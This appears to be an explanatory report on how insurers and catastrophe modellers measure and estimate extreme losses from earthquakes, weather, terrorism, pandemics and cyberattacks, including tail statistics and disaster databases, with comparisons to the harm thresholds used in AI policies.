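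The newest challenge for catastrophe models is the supershear earthquake, in which a rupture travels along a fault faster than the shear waves it produces. The effect resembles a sonic boom and carries stronger shaking further from the fault. Seismologists once thought such earthquakes were rare, but recent work suggests that they make up 36% of large earthquakes on faults where the two sides slide past each other, like the San Andreas in California. Wedmore and Sturgeon, who work for the insurer MS Amlin, report in *Supershear Earthquakes* (2026) that no catastrophe model currently includes them.

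Their main finding is that supershear earthquakes caused "up to 58%" of insured losses from major earthquakes over the past ten years. Their data cover eight earthquakes with insured losses of $22.6 billion in total. The 58% includes the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake in Japan, which they class as uncertain, and without it the share is about 34%. The models didn't necessarily miss all this damage, since the same earthquakes would have destroyed many buildings at an ordinary rupture speed.

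In a second, more useful calculation, Wedmore and Sturgeon took a model's simulated Californian earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more on faults of this type, picked 36% at random and scaled up their losses by a range of factors. For a typical insurance portfolio, losses at return periods below 100 years rose by less than 5%. The 200-year loss, which many insurers use to decide how much capital to hold, rose by roughly 5% to 10%. At 500 years, each doubling of the scaling factor added another 30% to 60%. It is still unknown how much extra damage a supershear earthquake does.

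Verisk and Moody's are already revising their American earthquake models to match a 2023 update of the national hazard map, and they could include the effect in the same revision. But full simulations of supershear rupture need a lot of computing power, and there are few measurements of shaking close to such a fault. For now, Wedmore and Sturgeon recommend that the modelling firms identify the long faults where it could happen and publish test scenarios with stronger shaking, which insurers can run against their own portfolios.

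## What do records of past disasters show about very large losses?

Catastrophe models simulate disasters that nobody has seen, but modellers use records of past losses to calibrate and test them, as Kron, Steuer and colleagues (2012) describe in *How to deal properly with a natural catastrophe database*. The same records can inform an AI threshold more directly, because they show how often disasters of a given size happen. The recorded frequency depends on the database, partly because each one has its own minimum size for a disaster.

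### Five databases and their minimum sizes

EM-DAT is the most widely cited of these databases. According to Damien Delforge of the Catholic University of Louvain, the university's disaster research centre set it up in 1988, originally with the World Health Organization, to help governments prepare for emergencies. It covers natural hazards and accidents, but EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* excludes conflict, so the database omits deliberate attacks, however many people they kill.

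Two reinsurers keep databases that focus more on financial losses. Swiss Re's, called sigma, goes back to 1970 and includes man-made disasters such as explosions, shipwrecks and terrorism, but not war. Munich Re's NatCatSERVICE covers only natural hazards. Munich Re publishes totals and analyses from it but, according to the company's *NatCatSERVICE*, keeps the event-level data private.

Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the modelling firm Verisk, estimates what each American catastrophe costs insurers. Its predecessors date back to 1949. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for many years kept a list of weather disasters that cost the country at least $1 billion.

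| Database | Minimum size of an event | Allowance for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| EM-DAT | 10 dead or missing, 100 people affected, an emergency declaration or a call for international aid | No dollar minimum |
| sigma (2025) | 20 dead or missing, 50 injured, 2,000 homeless, $136.3 million in total losses or $68.1 million in insured losses | Dollar minimums rise over time |
| NatCatSERVICE | Any harm to people or property | Dollar limits of its severity classes rise each decade |
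| PCS, United States | $25 million in insured losses, spread over many policyholders and insurers | None |
| US billion-dollar list | $1 billion in direct costs, insured or not | Consumer prices |

EM-DAT includes an event if it meets any one of the conditions in its *Entry Criteria*. Swiss Re Institute also requires an event to meet only one of its conditions, and it sets lower minimum insured losses for ships and aircraft.

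Each minimum is a severity threshold, and its purpose explains much of its size. Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* gives a minimum of $25 million for the United States but $2 billion for Japan, where PCS relies on a small panel of companies instead of a full survey of insurers. For cyberattacks that hit many insured companies, the minimum is $250 million. In 2005, PCS began assigning catastrophe numbers to terrorist attacks with losses of at least $5 million, because the federal law that backs terrorism insurance used that amount (Claims Journal, 2005). Anyone can check that reason, and PCS would have a clear basis for changing its threshold if Congress changed the law.

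EM-DAT's thresholds of 10 deaths or 100 people affected are less well justified. Radix's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* calls them arbitrary and gives the example of a village of 90 people that loses nine to lightning and copes with help from nearby, which EM-DAT would leave out. GFDRR's *Disaster records*, a guide from a World Bank partnership, points to a database called DesInventar that has effectively no minimum and so contains many small disasters that EM-DAT omits.

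Munich Re records almost every disaster and sorts them by severity. In 2010, a "major" catastrophe meant more than 100 deaths or $250 million in losses, and a "devastating" one meant more than 500 deaths or $650 million. The top class, which had no single numerical threshold, required that a disaster clearly exceed a region's ability to help itself, with thousands of deaths, hundreds of thousands of people homeless or substantial economic losses. Munich Re later proposed dollar limits that vary with a country's income, because a $100 million loss is much more serious for Haiti than for Germany. None of the AI thresholds adjusts for a country's income.

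The pairs of numbers also imply very different ratios of dollar losses to casualties. The ratio is $1.3 million per death for the "devastating" class, about $7 million per death for sigma, and $20 million per person killed or seriously injured for California's AI law. Nobody intended these ratios as valuations of life, but they determine which kind of disaster reaches a threshold first.

### Insured and total losses

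The share of a disaster's losses that insurers pay varies widely. The Chinese floods of June and July 2024 cost $12 billion, of which insurers paid $400 million, according to Munich Re's *Natural disasters in 2024* (2025). Hurricane Milton, that October, cost $38 billion, of which insurers paid $25 billion.

Insured losses are easier to measure than total losses because insurers record the claims they pay. Estimates of total losses therefore often start from the insured figure. *NatCatSERVICE* (Hedde, 2016) describes how Munich Re scales up that figure using the share of property insured in the country, then adjusts the result for what it knows about the event. Where little property is insured, a small error in that share causes a large error in the estimated total.

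Swiss Re's "total" losses include physical damage and the business interruption it directly causes, but not earnings lost by a damaged factory's customers or suppliers, or any wider fall in national income. Its figures for insured losses also exclude liability and life insurance. Swiss Re acknowledges that this understates the cost of man-made disasters. These omissions matter more for a cyberattack than for a hurricane, because a cyberattack may do very little physical damage.

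People who compile disaster databases also have to decide what caused a loss. Kron and colleagues count a wildfire as a natural disaster even if an arsonist lit it, because the weather determines how far it spreads. They count the collapse of a mining dam as natural only if something like extreme rain caused it. The same problem arises when an AI model helps somebody carry out an attack. California's law uses the phrase "materially contribute", which leaves much of this problem unresolved.

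### What happens to a fixed line of $1 billion

NOAA started its list of billion-dollar disasters in the late 1990s and at first did not adjust losses for inflation, so rising prices alone added disasters to the list. American consumer prices have roughly quadrupled since 1980, so a storm that did $250 million of damage then would cost about $1 billion at 2026 prices. NOAA began adjusting for inflation in 2011, after critics said the list was misleading.

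Adjusting for inflation ignores the extra property that now stands in a disaster's path, which made such a difference to estimates for a repeat of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. To account for it, analysts "normalise" the loss, usually by multiplying it by the growth in GDP since the event. Munich Re does this on a grid of one-degree cells, because a coastal county may have grown much faster than its country. NOAA put the loss from Hurricane Andrew at $58.9 billion in 2023 dollars, while an estimate normalised to 2023 was $119.9 billion.

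The billion-dollar list adjusts for inflation only, so its threshold has fallen relative to the economy. The threshold was equivalent to $250 million in 1980, about 0.009% of American GDP, and in 2026 it is about 0.003%. If disasters ten times as costly are roughly a tenth as common, as they are on this list, the lower threshold would nearly triple the count without any change in the weather. The actual count has risen more than that, from about three a year in the 1980s to 28, 27 and 23 in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters in 2025* (2026). The rest of the increase could come from worse weather, building in dangerous places, more expensive repairs or changes in how losses are recorded.

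In *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”*, the political scientist Roger Pielke (2024) argued that officials should not have cited the list of billion-dollar disasters as evidence of climate change. He accepts that humans are changing the climate but thinks only climate data can show it, since losses also reflect population and wealth. He attributes the upward trend in losses to those two factors.

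He also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce the list. Between two downloads in December 2022 and July 2023, NOAA added ten past events and removed three without explanation. For Hurricane Idalia in 2023, Florida reported about $310 million in insured losses by mid-November, yet NOAA's estimate rose to $3.6 billion. The list put Katrina's losses at $196 billion in 2023 dollars, while official figures from NOAA's hurricane centre, adjusted for inflation, came to $129 billion. For Harvey, the two figures were $156 billion and $75 billion. A threshold of $100 billion would therefore include Harvey using the list's figure but exclude it using the hurricane centre's.

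NOAA replied in a statement that the journalist Andrew Revkin published. It said the list was based on two decades of research and that the agency was working to add data on exposure and on smaller disasters. Adam Smith, who ran the list, added that Pielke had misunderstood several things and that NOAA would clear them up.

One of Pielke's charts shows the average loss per disaster falling by about 80% since 1980 as a share of GDP. *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters* (Blair Fix, 2025) showed that the billion-dollar threshold produces this decline. As the threshold falls relative to GDP, smaller and smaller disasters are counted, so the average has to fall even if nothing about disasters changes.

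Fix then recounted the disasters using a constant threshold of 0.008% of GDP. The average size of a disaster showed no trend, the number of disasters rose, and total losses rose slightly. The evidence for the rise in total losses was weak (p = 0.06). He admits that this threshold is as arbitrary as $1 billion, and that house prices rising faster than incomes might explain the increase. Fix is right about the chart, and Pielke can no longer use it to show that disasters are becoming less serious. But Fix concedes that the complaint about undocumented methods is fair, and his recount uses the same contested loss estimates.

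Smith left NOAA in April 2025 after coming under pressure to stop work on the list, he told Bloomberg Green (Carrier Management, 2025). On May 8, NOAA announced that there would be no updates beyond 2024, citing "evolving priorities, statutory mandates, and staffing changes" (*Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, 2025). Climate Central, a nonprofit, hired Smith and relaunched the list on October 22, promising to use the same methods. By September 2026 the list included 453 events since 1980, with a total cost of more than $3.2 trillion (Climate Central, *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*). The group has also been working on a companion record of disasters that cost as little as $100 million.

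An AI threshold in dollars will drift in the same way. At 3% inflation, an unadjusted statutory threshold of $1 billion loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years, and more relative to a growing economy.

### How often disasters of each size happen

The following table combines natural disasters and accidents worldwide, and excludes epidemics, famines and wars. Losses are total economic losses at today's prices. The counts are estimates, and are most reliable in the lower rows because disasters that kill 10,000 people or cost $100 billion rarely go unrecorded.

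| Size | Events per decade | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths | Several hundred | Hurricane Helene, 2024 (227); Typhoon Yagi, 2024 (851) |
| More than $1 billion | About 500 in recent years | Maui fires, 2023 |
| More than $10 billion | 30 to 40 in recent years | Thai floods, 2011; Hurricane Milton, 2024 |
| More than 1,000 deaths | 20 to 30 | Rana Plaza factory collapse, 2013; Moroccan earthquake, 2023 |
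| More than 10,000 deaths | About five | Tohoku earthquake, 2011; Turkish and Syrian earthquakes, 2023 |
| More than $100 billion | One or two | Sichuan earthquake, 2008; Hurricane Ian, 2022 |
| More than $200 billion | Fewer than one | Kobe earthquake, 1995; Tohoku earthquake, 2011 |

Katrina falls in the last row under NOAA's higher estimate and in the row above under the lower one. Very large events are much rarer when measured by insured loss. No disaster has cost insurers $100 billion in the dollars of its time, and only Katrina comes close after adjusting for inflation.

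California's death and damage thresholds are exceeded about equally often. Each decade, the world has several hundred disasters that kill more than 50 people and about 500 that cost more than $1 billion. OpenAI's older thresholds are badly matched. Disasters that kill thousands happen about once a year, but those that cost hundreds of billions of dollars happen once every fifteen or twenty years. If OpenAI's two thresholds are supposed to describe equally extreme events, the dollar figure is too high or the death figure is too low.

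The disasters that kill the most people are often not the ones that cause the most financial damage. Hurricane Milton killed 27 people, while the 2010 Haiti earthquake killed perhaps 200,000 and caused about $8 billion of damage. Climate Central's *Summary Statistics* lists 17,370 deaths in 431 billion-dollar disasters in the United States, an average of 40 each. A few hurricanes and heat waves account for a large part of those deaths, so a typical disaster on the list killed well under 50 people.

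The official count of COVID-19 deaths, seven million, is more than five times the number of people killed by natural disasters in the 30 years to 2023. Munich Re's average for those disasters was 42,000 deaths a year, or about 1.3 million in total. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

The pandemic's economic loss was just as exceptional. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that the pandemic would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024, around 45 times the cost of the Tohoku earthquake at today's prices. The two figures measure different kinds of loss, because a pandemic doesn't destroy buildings as an earthquake does. Property and casualty insurers paid only about $40 billion for the pandemic, roughly what the Los Angeles fires of 2025 cost them.

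Neither reinsurer's list of natural hazards includes human epidemics, so both omit COVID-19, the deadliest event of the past half-century. EM-DAT includes epidemics, but inconsistently. PreventionWeb's *What makes an epidemic a disaster* describes a survey in which experts agreed that epidemics are disasters but found it hard to define a threshold for them. They suggested criteria that vary by pathogen and account for disruption to hospitals. Anthropic's benchmark of "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 therefore refers to an event that most disaster databases have no category for.

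### Missing disasters and disputed deaths

Disaster databases miss more events the further back they go. Munich Re attributes a substantial part of the apparent rise in the number of disasters to better reporting, especially since the internet. The missing events hardly affect total losses, because a few very large events dominate each year's total and somebody always recorded those. So a long record can support an estimate for disasters with more than 10,000 deaths, but an estimate for those with more than 50 should use only recent decades.

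Disaster records have bigger gaps in poorer countries. EM-DAT lacks a damage estimate for about 63% of disasters since 1990 in low-income countries, compared with 31% in high-income ones. The gaps are most extreme for heat. *Reconciling theory with the reality of African heatwaves* (Harrington and Otto, 2020) found only two heat waves in sub-Saharan Africa in EM-DAT since 1900, with 71 deaths between them. Far more people must have died, but few hospitals or governments there count deaths from heat.

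Even well-studied disasters have disputed death tolls. Puerto Rico's government first attributed 64 deaths to Hurricane Maria in 2017. A year later it adopted George Washington University's estimate of 2,975, based on comparing all deaths in the months after the storm with the number expected without it. Both figures are defensible, because the first counts people whose death certificates mention the hurricane, while the second includes patients who died because the power stayed off. For the 2010 Haiti earthquake, EM-DAT lists about 222,000 deaths, while a report for the American aid agency USAID estimated between 46,000 and 85,000.

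These disputes rarely matter for a threshold of 50 deaths, since Maria and Haiti exceed it on any count, but they matter a great deal at 1,000. They would also matter for an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, because most of its victims would die the way Maria's did.

### How statisticians estimate the tail

Only one or two disasters a decade cause losses above $100 billion, so counting past events can't show how often losses would exceed $1 trillion. Statisticians instead fit a curve to the largest losses on record and extend it to larger ones.

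The simplest curve is the Pareto distribution. Choose a cut-off *u*, and consider only losses above it. The probability that such a loss *X* also exceeds some larger amount *x* is

P(*X* > *x*, given *X* > *u*) = (*u*/*x*)^*a*

The number *a* is the tail exponent, and a smaller *a* means a heavier tail. If a disaster has passed $1 billion, the chance that it also passes $100 billion is (1/100)^*a*, which depends strongly on *a*.

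| Tail exponent *a* | Chance that a $1 billion disaster exceeds $100 billion | Expected number in 500 such disasters | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 25 | 20 | Infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 5 | Infinite |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | $3 billion |

The world has had one or two disasters above $100 billion for every 500 or so above $1 billion, which suggests an exponent between 1 and 1.5. On the American list, four of the 453 events exceed $100 billion (Katrina, Harvey, Maria and Ian), or 1 in 113, which gives an exponent of about 1. Because this estimate rests on only four events, the true exponent could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.3.

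When *a* is 1, disasters ten times as large are a tenth as common, so those between $10 billion and $100 billion add as much to the mean as those between $1 billion and $10 billion. Every tenfold band adds $2.3 billion, and the Pareto curve has no upper limit, so the mean is infinite. It is also infinite when *a* is 0.7, because each band adds about twice as much as the one before. When *a* is 1.5, each band adds only about a third as much as the one before, so the mean is finite, at $3 billion.

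Real losses can't be infinite, because the world has only so much property and so many people, but capping the losses doesn't produce a dependable average. With an exponent of 0.7, the mean loss is $24 billion if losses are capped at $1 trillion and $103 billion if they are capped at $100 trillion. The mean then depends mostly on someone's judgement of the worst possible loss. The mean of past losses doesn't help either, because it is always finite, even when the underlying distribution has an infinite mean.

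Most losses don't follow a pure Pareto curve, so statisticians tend to use a more flexible relative, the generalised Pareto distribution. It describes the excess above the cut-off, *y* = *x* − *u*:

P(*X* − *u* > *y*, given *X* > *u*) = (1 + *ξy*/*β*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *β* stretches the curve, and the shape *ξ* determines how heavy the tail is. If *ξ* is positive, very large losses follow a Pareto tail with exponent *a* = 1/*ξ*, so the mean is infinite once *ξ* reaches 1. If *ξ* is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if it is negative, losses have a maximum. Extreme value theory justifies using this curve because it shows that, for a very wide class of distributions, the excesses above a high enough cut-off approximately follow a generalised Pareto curve, whatever the rest of the data look like.

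Choosing a high enough cut-off takes judgement, because a low one brings in ordinary losses that may follow a different pattern, while one set too high leaves too few events to fit. Analysts usually try several cut-offs and look for a range over which the exponent stays steady. They can't go below the minimum size in their database, such as EM-DAT's 10 deaths or NOAA's $1 billion.

The estimated chance of a very large loss can depend heavily on whether one event happened during the period of the record. Suppose, as an invented example, that five disasters caused losses of $1.2, $1.5, $2, $4 and $30 billion, and the cut-off is $1 billion. The Hill estimator, the standard estimate of the exponent for a Pareto tail, divides the number of losses by the sum of the natural logarithms of each loss over the cut-off. The logarithms add up to 6.07, so the exponent is 5/6.07, or 0.82. Without the largest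 disaster, it is 4/2.67, or 1.5, and the estimated chance that a disaster above the cut-off exceeds $100 billion drops from about 1 in 44 to 1 in 1,000. The standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events, so it takes about 100 events to estimate the exponent to within 20%.

### Terrorist attacks and epidemics

Deliberate attacks and disease are the perils most like the AI scenarios, and researchers have fitted tail distributions to data on both. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how surprising the attacks of September 11, 2001 were, given the history of terrorism. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, which lists 2,749 deaths from the attack on New York.

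They resampled the record many times, chose a new cut-off and fitted a new tail each time, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large, so the result reflects the uncertainty about the cut-off. A rough version of the calculation starts with the thousand or so attacks that killed ten or more people and an exponent of about 1.4 above that point. (They report 2.4, the exponent for the distribution's density, which is always one larger than the exponent for the chance of exceeding a given size.) The chance that an attack with at least ten deaths reaches 2,749 is then (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600. Across a thousand such attacks, the chance of at least one that large is 32%.

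Their full estimate was 11% to 35%, a wide range mainly because they tried three kinds of curve, all of which fitted the existing data reasonably well. The Pareto tail gave the highest figures, and a lognormal curve, whose tail eventually falls off faster, gave the lowest. An event that many people had called unimaginable was therefore plausible given the record, and this remained true when they used only attacks before 1999.

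The method's weakest assumption is that attacks are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. Terrorist groups learn, copy one another and break up, and governments adopt defences such as locks on cockpit doors. Clauset and Woodard also estimated a chance of very roughly 20% to 50% of another attack on that scale in the decade from 2012, if attacks continued at about their recent rate. None occurred, which is mild evidence against the higher estimates, though even the 50% estimate left an even chance of a decade without one.

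Epidemics appear to have even heavier tails. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled several hundred outbreaks since 1600 and measured the intensity of each, defined as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. A generalised Pareto curve with an exponent of 0.71 fitted intensities across four orders of magnitude. The rate of epidemics had varied greatly over the centuries, and they estimated that the yearly probability of an extreme one could as much as triple in the coming decades as new diseases pass from animals to people.

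That exponent applies to intensity, so it can't be used directly in a formula for deaths. A slow epidemic such as HIV/AIDS can kill tens of millions at a fairly low intensity. Many of the outbreaks also happened before antibiotics and modern vaccines. They may provide little evidence about how deadly the same germs would be now, and none about engineered germs.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail risk of contagious diseases*, studied total deaths in 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people. They fitted a generalised Pareto tail to the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. The estimated shape parameter *ξ* was 1.62, which means a tail exponent of about 0.6 and an infinite mean. Since an epidemic can't kill more people than exist, they transformed the data to respect that limit before fitting the curve, then converted the results back to get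 a finite average. They concluded that forecasts of average deaths are close to useless for pandemics, and that governments should prepare for the extremes.

Death tolls for historical epidemics are uncertain. Estimates for the sixth-century Justinianic plague run to tens of millions, but Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague: An inconsequential pandemic?*, found little trace of deaths on that scale in evidence such as coins, papyri and pollen. Cirillo and Taleb allowed for this uncertainty by varying the death tolls at random and leaving out some of the epidemics, which barely changed the exponent. This makes sense because the fit depends on the logarithms of the losses, and an error of a factor of two changes a logarithm very little.

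Gaps in the historical record are harder to fix. Chroniclers wrote down the plagues that emptied cities but ignored many that killed a few hundred thousand people across a continent. If smaller epidemics are missing from the sample, the tail looks heavier than it is, and resampling the recorded death tolls can't correct for the missing ones.

With only 25 events, the sampling error is also large. The standard error of *ξ* is about 0.5, so a conventional 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 2.6, which corresponds to exponents from 1.7 down to 0.4. The exponents above 1 in that range give a finite mean. Under the simple Pareto rule, the chance that an epidemic with 200,000 deaths goes on to kill 20 million could be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 6.

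## How are terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks modelled when past losses are few?

The chance of a very large epidemic is uncertain by a factor of several hundred when estimated from past epidemics, and the record of large cyberattacks is even shorter. Insurers who cover these perils still need an estimate, so modellers simulate these events much as they simulate hurricanes.

Terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks are harder to model than hurricanes. Terrorists may choose the most vulnerable targets, and a virus or a faulty software update can reach every continent in days, while wind damage is limited to the area the storm hits. Insurers can also check a wind model against hundreds of thousands of claims, but they have no claims from a nuclear attack. Modellers use engineering, epidemiology and expert opinion to fill these gaps.

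### Attackers who choose their targets

American insurers mostly covered terrorism without charging for it until the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost them more than $30 billion. In 2002, the modelling firms AIR, Risk Management Solutions (RMS) and EQECAT released terrorism models.

Terrorism models start with a list of possible targets, such as airports, stadiums and government buildings, and a list of attack types. Each pairing of a target with an attack type is one event. Engineers estimate the damage using blast physics and models of how contaminants drift. The exposure data have to include people as well as buildings, because workers' compensation insurance pays for employees who are killed or injured at work.

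Frequency is harder to estimate. AIR gathered former officials of the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department and used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. RMS also consulted experts, but it used game theory to distribute attacks across targets, assuming that attackers switch to a less guarded target when their first choice is well protected.

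Suppose an attacker can choose between target A, where a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, and target B, where it would do $6 billion. Either attack has a 50% chance of success. An attacker who wants the most expected damage picks A, at $5 billion against $3 billion. Then guards at A cut the chance of success there to 20%, and the expected damage to $2 billion. A model that holds fixed the odds of each target being chosen would show a 60% reduction in expected losses. But the attacker now prefers B, so the expected damage falls only to $3 billion, a 40% reduction, and whoever insures B now bears all of the expected loss.

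There is some evidence that attackers move to softer targets when security tightens. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism model for treating terrorists' choices as chance events with fixed odds. But attackers don't always move to a softer target. Security at the World Trade Center was much tighter after a bombing in 1993, yet al-Qaeda still chose it in 2001 for its symbolic value and used a different method of attack.

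Game theory can only divide attacks among targets. In the example, it predicts that the next attack will be on B, but not whether it will come next month or in thirty years. The overall rate has to come from experts or from statistical fits to past attacks, and both leave it very uncertain.

Modelled losses from terrorism depend heavily on the weapon and the city. In 2006, the American Academy of Actuaries published estimates of insured losses in New York of about $12 billion for a truck bomb and $778 billion for a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Workers' compensation made up $484 billion of the larger figure, so most of the modelled cost came from harm to people at work. The estimate for the same class of attack in Des Moines, Iowa, was $42 billion. The *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), from the US Treasury's Federal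 Insurance Office, cites a maximum of $625 billion from RMS for attacks of this kind.

American insurers that sell workers' compensation must also cover terrorism, including attacks with these weapons, according to the Federal Insurance Office. The estimates describe what would happen in a chosen scenario, so they have no return period. To estimate one, an analyst would need to know how often such attacks happen and how often they hit New York rather than Des Moines, since the choice of city alone changes the loss by a factor of eighteen.

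### Scenarios without probabilities

Insurers can estimate their loss from one fully specified disaster, known as a deterministic scenario, without estimating how often it would happen. Lloyd's of London is a marketplace in which groups of investors called syndicates insure large risks. Since the 1990s, it has required syndicates to report what they would lose in a common set of "realistic disaster scenarios", which include hurricanes, earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Because every syndicate uses the same events, Lloyd's can add up the losses and see whether the whole market is too exposed to one of them.

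Since 2017, the US Treasury has used its yearly data call to ask insurers what they would lose in a hypothetical terrorist attack. The Treasury specifies the location and nature of the attack, with assumptions about deaths, injuries and property damage. Each insurer then works out what it would owe under the policies it has in force, and how much of that its reinsurers and the government would pay.

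The 2025 scenario was an attack in Newark, New Jersey, and the insurers' loss estimates totalled about $1.5 billion. In 2026, Treasury chose a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, and the total was $14.6 billion. Property damage and workers' compensation in Ashburn came to about $1.6 billion, almost the same as in Newark. The other $13 billion or so came from cyber insurance, through the cloud services that those data centres support, so an insurer that looked only at the buildings it covered in Ashburn would have missed nearly nine-tenths of the loss.

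Both totals leave out small insurers. They also leave out liability claims, which Treasury considers too hard to project. Liability made up an estimated 12% of insured losses from the September 11 attacks. Treasury writes a new scenario every year (Federal Register, 2026), so the rise from 2025 to 2026 isn't a trend.

The data call is a good way to find out what insurance policies would pay. Treasury specifies the physical severity of the event, and insurers supply their exposure and policy terms, but nobody estimates the probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) presents the data call as an example of how to estimate losses from events that have never happened, and proposes adding probabilities. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters would estimate the loss and probability of each. The paper recommends keeping the teams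 independent, which seems wise, since people who have spent weeks imagining a disaster may come to find it likely.

### Simulated pandemics

Pandemic modellers build a catalogue of simulated outbreaks, the counterpart of a hurricane event set. The best-documented example is in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues. It covers respiratory diseases caused by new influenza viruses and coronaviruses, along with Ebola, Marburg and Nipah.

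Each simulated outbreak starts when an animal virus infects a person. The disease then spreads through the population and along travel routes, and the model accounts for how well governments can detect and contain it. The modellers use the death tolls from the simulated outbreaks to draw an exceedance curve, as they would with storm losses. They prefer this to a curve drawn from the sparse record of past outbreaks, partly because viruses seem to jump from animals to people more often than they used to.

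Madhav and colleagues estimate from a model that respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year and Ebola-like fevers kill 26,000, with 72% of the fever deaths in Africa. They put the annual chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3%, a return period of 33 to 50 years. Ginkgo Biosecurity, whose team built the model, gives a range of 2.5% to 3.3% and notes that a 2% annual chance becomes 78% over a 75-year lifetime.

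An average of 2.5 million deaths a year implies that the catalogue contains pandemics far deadlier than COVID-19. If outbreaks at least as deadly as COVID-19 account for even half of that average, they must kill around 40 million to 60 million people each.

The historical record provides only a weak test of the model's estimate of 2% to 3% a year. The 1918 influenza is the only other respiratory pandemic since 1900 to have killed as many people as COVID-19. Two events in about 125 years is a rate of 1.6% a year, but with so few events the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 5.8%. The model's estimate falls within that interval, but so would one five times lower or nearly twice as high.

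Madhav and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because they leave out bacteria, diseases carried by insects, and pathogens that nobody has yet identified as a threat. They also leave out deliberate releases and laboratory accidents. Including these would require modelling the abilities and strategies of terrorist groups and the safety practices of individual laboratories. So the best published pandemic model gives no frequency for the type of pandemic that AI developers worry about most. Its epidemiological part would still be useful, since a virus spreads between people in much the same way wherever it came from.

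In a 2023 version of the study, Madhav and colleagues released some of the supporting data but kept the model's code private for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't rerun it.

### When a death count triggers a payment

In 2017, the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds to get cash quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. The bonds paid high interest, but investors would lose some or all of their money if a disease met the contract's conditions, which included a death threshold. AIR modelled the risk and checked whether an outbreak qualified.

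For a coronavirus, the riskier class of bond could pay out once 250 people had died, and the safer class once 2,500 had. Those thresholds were low, but the contract also required that at least 20 people had died in a second country, that twelve weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak, and that cases were growing fast enough in the poorer countries the scheme covered.

An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for it, because almost all the deaths were in one country.

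COVID-19 had killed more than 2,500 people by late February 2020. The twelve weeks ended on March 23, but AIR's first calculation after that found that the outbreak had not passed the growth test. AIR confirmed the payout on April 17, when the official death toll was around 150,000. The scheme then paid $195.8 million, its maximum for a coronavirus, from the bonds and some related contracts, an average of about $3 million for each of 64 countries. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second bond issue later that year.

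The extra conditions were added because investors wanted to insure against pandemics, not local outbreaks, and needed tests that a third party could check from published figures. But each condition could delay or block a payment on its own, and the count of confirmed deaths depended on testing, which was scarce in the countries the scheme was meant to help. In the end, the death thresholds of 250 and 2,500 had little influence on when the money arrived.

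### Cyberattacks and shared software

Insurers use "accumulation" to mean many insured losses arising from one cause at the same time. For hurricanes, they limit it by not insuring too many houses on one stretch of coast. Geographic limits help much less with cyberattacks, because an insurer's customers in forty countries may all rely on the same cloud provider or operating system, so that one failure hits them together.

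Everyday cyber losses, such as a data breach at one company, are frequent enough to model with ordinary statistics. In a white paper, the Cyber Industry Steering Group recommends fitting a model of these losses to historical claims and using a separate catastrophe model for losses that strike many companies at once. There is little data for the catastrophe model, because the largest events so far have cost insurers modest amounts.

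| Event | What happened | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | Ransomware hit about 300,000 computers in 150 countries | About $60 million |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Destructive malware spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide | More than $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A security company's faulty update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers | Several hundred million dollars to $1.5 billion |

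Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake* gives the losses for NotPetya and CrowdStrike. Most of the NotPetya claims fell on policies that weren't written for cyberattacks but didn't exclude them, so looking only at cyber insurance would have missed most of the loss. The gap between insured and total losses was even larger for WannaCry, for which the Federal Insurance Office cites an estimated economic cost of $4 billion.

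The CrowdStrike failure would have cost insurers far more if repairs had taken three days. Cyber policies usually pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often of several hours. According to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Reaches $16.6 Billion in 2024*, companies restored 90% of the affected systems within twelve hours, generally inside that period. A modeller therefore has to estimate how long an outage lasts as well as how many computers it hits.

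Lloyd's has published scenarios with much larger losses. In 2017, it estimated that an extreme failure at a cloud provider would cause $53 billion in economic losses, with a range of $15 billion to $121 billion. An attack on a widely shared software flaw would cause $9.7 billion to $28.7 billion. Insurance would have covered only 7% to 13% of such losses. In 2023, Lloyd's estimated that an attack on a major payments system could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years.

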